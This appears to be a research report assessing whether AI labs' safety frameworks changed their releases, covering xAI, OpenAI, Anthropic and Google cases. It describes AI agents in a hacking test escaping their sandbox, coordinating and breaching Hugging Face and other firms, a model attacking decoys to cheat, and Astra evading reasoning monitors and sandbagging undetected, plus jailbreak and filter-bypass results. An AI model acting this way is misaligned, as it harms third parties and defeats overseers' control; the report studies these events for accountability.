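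Google faced a similar complaint in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for harder problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the Midas Project's findings, Google first told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done more safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

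Gallagher infers that people had been using an unannounced new model for seven days. The timing suggests this but does not prove it. A company can also get much more out of an existing model by giving it more computing time for each answer, in which case the jump in the score would still have been a reason to test again. (The Midas Project also accuses OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes.)

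### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI never signed the White House commitments, but it did sign the ones in Seoul. Its February 2025 draft framework consisted largely of placeholders, Gallagher writes. The company then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The full framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

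In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card. It did not answer questions about whether a card existed or would be published, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders could not tell how good the tests were or whether the results called for more safeguards. xAI published its first model card at about the same time as its framework. At the end of August, TIME was still reporting that Grok 4 had no safety report.

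The August framework made xAI much easier to check because it set a numerical limit. xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. One week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was made for coding.

The condition, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, makes no exception for coding models. Coding models also often work as agents, and an agent that lies about what it has done may be more dangerous than a chatbot that lies. On the public evidence, this is the clearest breach among these cases, because xAI wrote down a limit, reported a score well above it and released the model anyway. Keeping to the limit would have meant delaying a product.

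The breach probably matters less for safety than for xAI's credibility. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, so a model could pass and still be dangerous. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just within the limit. The company may have made the model more honest, or mainly worked on the score. xAI (2025) states that its December 2025 framework complies with a new California law, which makes the company's later conduct harder to credit to a voluntary promise.

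### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute means computing power, mainly specialized chips, and chips used for safety research can't train the next product or serve customers at the same time.

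OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They all said the team never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker two years later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

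OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described relying more on testing models in development and less on theoretical work about future ones. Their reply, as Kahn reports it, did not address the 20%.

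It is less certain that OpenAI broke the pledge as worded than that the team went short of compute. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the pledge could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest of the 20 in the fourth. By the end of the first year, OpenAI could therefore have owed the team as many as 20 units or as few as 1.

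A share of 1–2% falls far short of the pledge on the first two readings but might have been on schedule on the third. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge through alignment work by other teams. It is hard to believe that OpenAI meant this in 2023, when it was using the figure to show how serious it was. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but their accounts matched each other and Leike's public complaint. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the team what it had led people to expect.

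This promise also shows that a precise-looking number helps little if outsiders cannot see what it measures. Anyone can see on the day of a release that a system card is missing, but the public learned about the missing compute only because people who had seen the team's budgets talked to reporters.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute updates its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a broader assessment, about twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

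Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the results across the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
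|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

(The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

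The institute's own views affect its grades. It supports a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and one of its 37 indicators gives credit to companies that endorse this position. Its concern with extinction is also reflected in a graded area it calls existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. Without that area, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9 and OpenAI's to about 2.4, but the top four would stay in the same order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on the institute's views on extinction, though a different panel might have given every company higher grades.

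The index credits the leading companies with some substantial work. It praises Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework and good tests of whether its models scheme or can do AI research on their own. It praises OpenAI for the range of risks it tests for, its use of outside testers, and its regular reports on malicious users it has stopped. It also praises Google DeepMind for watermarking and for extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and Meta for paying people who find flaws related to catastrophic risks.

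Even so, the institute concludes that the published frameworks have "weak teeth". They rarely set numerical thresholds, and they often lack independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. xAI's framework received a D, only slightly better than the D- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had not published a framework.

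This matches SaferAI's conclusions, but it is not fully independent confirmation because the institute used SaferAI's criteria for frameworks and some of its evidence. The experts' individual grades are also confidential, which makes the index harder to check than SaferAI's scores. The index's specific findings are more useful than its letter grades. For example, it includes OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

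## Have frameworks changed the safeguards or access terms of released models?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that it said might give an amateur real help with a biological weapon. All three companies added safeguards, which are the best evidence so far that a framework can change a product.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called this the RSP's "first real test". A model meets the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

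The most informative test was a trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average scores were 25% without Claude, 42% with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Opus 4, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.

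Dividing 63% by the control group's 25% gives what Anthropic calls the uplift, about 2.5. According to Anthropic's analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, so Opus 4 had passed. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was sensible with so few participants, because a control score of 22% would have raised the uplift to almost 2.9. Anthropic's higher mark, an uplift of 5 for significant additional risk, was less useful because no model could have reached it in this trial. Even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the control group's.

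Other results were mixed. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 83%, above the 80% that Anthropic treats as a sign that a model needs ASL-3. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially raised the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

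Written tests of biorisk are becoming less informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models quickly approach perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests. Trials with people are more informative but rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running such a trial.

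The RSP called for the higher standard when a result was unclear, so the rule applied to Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* acknowledges this rule but presents Anthropic's decision as a precaution, stating that the RSP "allows us to err on the side of caution". The company's discretion was in judging that a result of 2.5 was too close to 2.8 to be clear.

The main new safeguard was a set of language models that scan users' prompts and Claude's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. At first these filters covered only biological weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field, because Anthropic expects an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic also runs slower, more accurate monitoring, watches black markets, and pays up to $26,000 to people who report a universal jailbreak. It exempts some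 vetted organisations from the filters.

To protect the model's weights from theft, Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the company a chance to notice. (Anthropic also changed the ASL-3 security rules just before the release.)

Anthropic has published little about how much compute its safeguards use or how many harmless requests they block. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions "only moderate compute overhead" and an expectation that wrongly blocked requests will affect a narrow range of use, but gives no figure for either. The one figure in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) comes from a test in which researchers quickly retrained a filter to stop new jailbreaks, and the share of harmless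 advanced biology questions it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Ordinary users rarely ask such questions, but a working biologist would find that rate of blocking a serious nuisance.

The evidence that the filters work is fairly good. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past it on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautions that the filters on its released models are smaller and block fewer harmless requests, which might make them easier to beat. But on a collection of attacks that outsiders had devised against an early version, the new system blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. Outside testers and others found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before the release, and Anthropic said it had a fix for each.

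Whether this met the RSP's standard depends on how one reads it. The policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others could read it more strictly. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Many readers would expect more from "robust", but that rate would still be a large improvement on 2023, when, according to Anthropic, almost anyone could use such jailbreaks.

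Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. According to the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still applies ASL-3 safeguards, and it now treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones.

### OpenAI's first High rating in biology

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. It had already put early versions of the required safeguards on o3, a model below the threshold.

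Four weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, called it the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it worried that a series of small improvements could push a model over it without any one of them looking important.

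OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and to withhold detailed instructions on biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Two filters check every conversation. The first flags anything about biology, and the second, a slower reasoning model, classifies the flagged content as dangerous or not. OpenAI can also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

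In June an OpenAI representative had said such defences needed "near perfection" (Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025)). The individual layers fell well short of that. On prompts written by testers with relevant doctorates, the model's training produced a safe answer 88% of the time. The first filter caught 96% of biology content, and the second caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. If the three layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the hardest prompts would get past them all. The true figure could be higher or lower, since OpenAI measured the layers on different test sets and a skilled attacker looks for prompts on which they fail together. Someone who needs many answers over several weeks would also risk a ban each time.

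OpenAI accepted more wrong refusals in order to catch more harmful material. About 35% of what the second filter flagged in the difficult set was harmless. The wrong refusals mostly affect biologists and students, and OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers. By 2026 it was sponsoring access to a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for "trusted developers" of defences against pandemics, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

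Outsiders tested these safeguards more thoroughly than those of most earlier releases. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven, but had not yet given the institute the updated system to test when it released the product. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three ways past some of the defences but not all. It judged the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools.

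Testing continued after the release. By September the UK institute had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Some weaknesses let dangerous content through without triggering the filters. OpenAI says the institute judged that, near the end of the testing, an attacker needed sophisticated techniques and would have triggered many warnings while developing them. Separately, a US government team found a way to take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

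AI Lab Watch points out in *ChatGPT Agent* that after a company fixes the weaknesses testers find, nobody knows how hard the next one will be to find. It also calls any claim by OpenAI to have High-level protection against theft "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, who answered questions about making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. On abrin they averaged 45% without ChatGPT agent and 51% with it, and on anthrax they averaged 38% without it and 37% with it. These results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's participants used the product with its safeguards on, whereas Anthropic had removed them. OpenAI's small differences could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the model had little to offer in the first place. Seven biosecurity experts who tried a version without refusals thought it could help people considerably,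 especially those with some laboratory experience.

OpenAI's framework required safeguards once the company had rated the model High, but it did not clearly require that rating on suspicion alone. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presents the decision to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers. Transformer was less comfortable with it, and wrote that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies" (Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025)). Both are right about this case, because OpenAI interpreted its evidence cautiously, but little in its framework would have stopped it from deciding that the same evidence did not justify a High rating. OpenAI was similarly cautious a few weeks later, when it also treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High (OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*).

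### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of its Critical Capability Levels, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches the level. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach an alert threshold, for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Google says it added safeguards and tested more often, but it has published little about the safeguards.

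The biological case is better documented. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the company could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Fifteen experts, eight of them from inside the company, worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated that it gave substantially more help than web searches in some parts of an attack.

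Google responded with filters, limits on each person's use of the model, monitoring with human review, and the power to disable accounts. As its framework required, staff wrote a safety case, a structured argument that these measures dealt with the risks, and an internal council reviewed it before the launch. The model card contains no figures for how often the filters work or how often they block harmless requests. Outside groups had tested the model's capabilities but had only interim results at launch. These safeguards are harder to assess from outside than the other two companies' 2025 safeguards against biological misuse.

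This is also the only one of the three releases with a public hint of a delay. While Deep Think was still an experimental feature, Google said it was "taking extra time" for safety evaluations, SecurityBrief Asia reported. Google was presumably also still improving the product, so it is unclear how much, if at all, safety evaluations delayed the launch.

In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level. By then Google had rewritten its framework, and under the new version the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold for these weapons. The old definition covered models that could significantly assist someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers models whose help would lead to additional expected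 harm "at severe scale".

Google says the new definition better matches real-world harm. This has some merit, since a model can know a great deal and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Google also drew on early results from an independent trial in which novices did physical lab work with help from AI models. But Google changed its measure and then reported a lower result, which invites suspicion, particularly as Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some biology tests. Google did keep its safeguards in place.

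Google's cyber results show how far apart the alert threshold and the critical level can be. In a test of hacking skills, Deep Think solved 4 of 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Both models were above the alert threshold and below the critical level, although Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set.

### Mythos for some customers, Fable for the rest

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos model, only to selected organisations. It restricted access mainly because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws in important programs before attackers had an equally capable tool.

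The RSP did not require this, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. A company with the same framework and less cautious leaders could have sold the model to everyone.

Anthropic later began selling the same abilities more widely by offering one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This extends the exemptions that Anthropic already gave vetted users under ASL-3, and it means that much of the protection against misuse depends on vetting rather than filters. An impostor who gets approved, or a thief who steals an approved customer's login, would face much weaker safeguards.

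Anthropic's RSP requires the company to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable are voluntary. OpenAI later limited access to Astra's cyber abilities as well, under a framework that does cover cyberattacks.

### How much credit do the frameworks deserve?

| Case | Did a written rule call for action? | Did the company act? | Did acting cost it something? | Can an outsider confirm it? |
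|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes, once Anthropic could not rule out the threshold | Yes | Some computing power and wrong refusals, but no known delay | The filters yes, the security mostly not |
| ChatGPT agent | Yes, once OpenAI had rated it High | Yes | Wrong refusals, but no known delay | Largely, through government and private testers |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Yes, a safety case before launch | Yes | Perhaps some time | Only that Google says so |
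| Claude Mythos Preview | No | Yes | Probably some sales | The limited access yes, the motives not |

A sceptic would argue that the frameworks demanded little of the companies. In 2025 all three companies released a valuable model without any long delay that outsiders can confirm, and all three decided for themselves that their safeguards were good enough. Filters that use a moderate amount of computing power and annoy some biologists are a minor drawback compared with the benefit of releasing a flagship product. On this view, the companies would have done the same without the frameworks, since no company wants to be associated with a biological attack.

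Anthropic's account of the timing supports the view that companies wrote the frameworks to get safeguards ready in time. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic saw that its next model might come near the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, and it decided to prepare them before it knew whether it would need them.

Anthropic and OpenAI might have built similar filters against universal jailbreaks without their frameworks, out of fear of scandal, but probably later and with less testing by people paid to break them. Companies feared scandal well before 2025, yet for years they sold models that almost anyone could jailbreak, and Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that this was still true of most models. The filters came after the RSP required robustness to persistent misuse.

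The sceptic is right, however, that the 2025 cases provide little evidence about whether a framework would make a company delay a release for months while a competitor took its customers. There is no public evidence that any of these companies had to keep a finished model off the market until its safeguards were ready.

Limiting access to Mythos came closer to a real sacrifice, but limited access can also be good business. A company short of chips may earn more from a few large customers than from millions of small ones, and a reputation for having a model too dangerous to sell can also attract customers. But Anthropic put Fable on general sale once it had safeguards it trusted, which suggests that it wanted the wider market and had been giving something up by waiting. Outsiders can't tell how much, because Anthropic hasn't published its costs or its forecasts of demand.

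## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest risk level?

In August 2026 OpenAI faced the strictest rule in its Preparedness Framework for the first time. Its next model, Astra, seemed so good at hacking that it might be Critical, the level at which the April 2025 version of the framework requires a halt to development. OpenAI announced this on 7 August and released the model on 3 September. During those weeks the company was also tightening its security because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, so some of what looks like the framework's effect was a response to that breach.

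### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a piece of flawed software in a closed environment and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Agents that were stuck reached the internet, which OpenAI had meant to block, and broke into companies' systems to look for solutions.

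OpenAI had also meant the agents to work separately. But Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the incident with METR, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. They obtained some private data and login details for internal systems. None of this improved their scores. Most already had the right answer, and many kept going because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it.

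Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and none came from Astra.

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it said it had deliberately left its usual product safeguards off because the test was meant to measure the models' full capabilities. Such tests are normal under the framework, but the only protection left is the closed environment and whoever is watching the agents. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running that software on the research model. According to Constantin, Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

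OpenAI did receive more ordinary warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw models getting onto the open internet, and an alert on 27 June did not stop the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and the attacks on outside companies began within days. OpenAI began investigating only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

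The breach had already tested the framework at the High level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, and the April text requires safeguards against a High model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The text does not define large-scale use, and OpenAI could argue that running a test does not count as use. But the tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and some of them did almost exactly what OpenAI had written the rule to prevent. OpenAI therefore lacked the protection the rule was meant to provide, whether or not it broke the rule as written.

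### From suspicion to release

OpenAI first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes both steps.

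Astra's test results came in early August. The table compares what OpenAI did with what the April 2025 text required.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the April 2025 text required |
|---|---|---|
| After the breach | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | No pause, but safeguards against a High model's misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Extra safeguards during development for any model forecast to reach Critical |
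| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run and many Astra projects were still on hold | The same |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | The same |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with limits on its advanced cyber abilities | Safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk, with leadership's approval |

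The third column is based on the reading of the rules most favourable to OpenAI, in which the halt applies only from the day the company formally rated the model Critical. Under a stricter reading, the halt would start on 7 August.

### Did development halt?

OpenAI's April text gives examples of suitable safeguards for a High model but none for a Critical one. The halt was to last until the company had specified a standard for Critical models.

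OpenAI had expected to update its safety framework before Astra reached the highest risk level, but it did not. On 18 August it was still planning the revision, and it released Astra under the old version. It also did not publish anything called a Critical standard before the release.

OpenAI continued some development of Astra. On 7 August it paused only the work that fell short of its new security controls, and eleven days later it confirmed that some training and testing met those controls and was going ahead. Its 7 August statement quoted the framework's definition of Critical, the highest risk level, nearly word for word but left out the requirement to halt development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards, which is milder than the halt OpenAI had written.

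One reasonable defence of OpenAI is that the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and before 1 September OpenAI only suspected that Astra had. For a model that is forecast to reach that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution", and OpenAI did add safeguards.

The other defence is that OpenAI had specified a standard. By 18 August it had written down stronger requirements for isolating risky work, cutting it off from the internet and testing the barriers continuously, and it applied the strictest level to Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it. OpenAI also keeps an internal Safeguards Report and withholds parts of it because they could help attackers. Those parts may contain a Critical standard that outsiders can't read. OpenAI has not publicly explained why the August controls are enough for a Critical model.

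Even if both defences are valid, the halt rule achieved very little. If the suspicion on 7 August was enough to trigger it, OpenAI broke the rule by continuing some of the work. If only the formal rating could trigger it, the rule first applied on the day OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough for release, when there was nothing left to stop. The requirement for safeguards during development had more effect.

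Under the second reading, the rule takes effect only when the company issues the rating, which makes it easy to satisfy and also gives the company a reason to finish its safeguards before rating the model. OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it rated Astra Critical. That run was training future versions of Astra, which the company presumably expected to be at least as capable. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the rating for this purpose, and it may have needed until September to finish its tests.

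### What the breach caused and what the threshold caused

OpenAI's two accounts of the slowdown differ slightly. On 18 August it said it was slowing down because of both the breach and Astra's test results, and it listed the two-week pause as part of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, links the pause to the breach alone. If this second, more specific account is right, OpenAI would have paused for those two weeks even if it had never written a framework.

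The breach also led OpenAI to extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, for any purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes other measures for Astra, such as encrypting saved copies of the model and testing its alignment before employees could use it widely. These came after the suspicion of a Critical rating, and OpenAI says the framework required safeguards for internal use, so the framework was a large part of the reason for them. But some probably built on work that OpenAI had already started because of the breach.

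It is harder to say which of the two events led OpenAI to hold back its largest training run. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment and a more secure training environment, and both events gave it reasons to want them. The run was for later models, so holding it back may not have delayed Astra.

The framework delayed Astra's release by at most 27 days, from 7 August, when OpenAI first suspected that the model had reached the threshold, to 3 September. The actual delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI was rebuilding its research systems during those weeks anyway. As with the imaginary Larkspur, calculating the delay would require knowing when the model would otherwise have come out, and OpenAI has not published an earlier release date.

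Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber abilities. But OpenAI had seen those abilities in a painful breach only weeks earlier. A company with the same framework and no breach might have been much less willing to stop work.

OpenAI wrote that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The only figure it published is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Monitoring does not cover everything the company does, so the increase in its total computing use is smaller. It is still a substantial expense, because OpenAI could use the same chips to serve customers.

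### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

The evidence for the Critical rating was good. OpenAI's experts asked Astra, without giving it hints, to find unknown flaws in a widely used, well-protected browser and turn them into a working attack. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after 12 more hours against the official release. It also found and exploited flaws in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

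Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Since the definition of Critical is about well-defended systems, OpenAI could have cited this result to support a lower rating, but it chose the higher one, as it had for ChatGPT agent the year before.

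To justify the release, OpenAI had to show that criminals could not easily misuse the model and that the model would not attack anything on its own. It offered four main pieces of evidence.

**Refusals.** On a set of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI had other AI models write the jailbreaks specifically to beat its earlier models, and half came from attacking models it had used to train Astra. The improvement is still large. Someone who tried ten of these prompts at random would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's training, and more than a 99% chance with GPT-5.6 Sol. They would then still have to get past OpenAI's filters. Four outside companies tested the model and its safeguards together and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria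 for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new ones, which it says it has dealt with.

OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test behind the July breach and placed decoy targets nearby, which an agent could attack to get the answer by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys of this kind, which makes the result more impressive. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the test covers only two planted targets and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

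OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity inside the company. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July the agents had worked for days, so a response within an hour would be a great improvement, although a fast agent can do a lot in that time. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools and can pause or end a task automatically. It acknowledges that harm can occur before the system stops a task, and that the monitoring does not cover one of the ways developers connect to the model.

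OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. When asked to write code proving that a flaw is exploitable, Astra complied fully 2.4% of the time for ordinary users and 92% for users in the programme. As with Anthropic's Mythos, much now depends on whom the company lets in. The limits will also stop some businesses and agencies from finding and repairing their own weaknesses, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out.

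OpenAI also tested its older product safeguards after the July breach and concluded that they would have prevented it. This is reassuring about customers' use of the models but less so about OpenAI's own tests, where it had deliberately switched those safeguards off. For those tests, the company's new internal isolation and monitoring matter more.

### Weaker monitoring

On the day of the release, OpenAI prominently disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A reasoning model usually writes out its thoughts before it acts, and a second model can check them for signs of bad intentions. Astra writes less and is less likely to include incriminating thoughts. It is also much better at controlling what it writes. In one group of tests, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 61% of the time, compared with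 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also instructed both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that could read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

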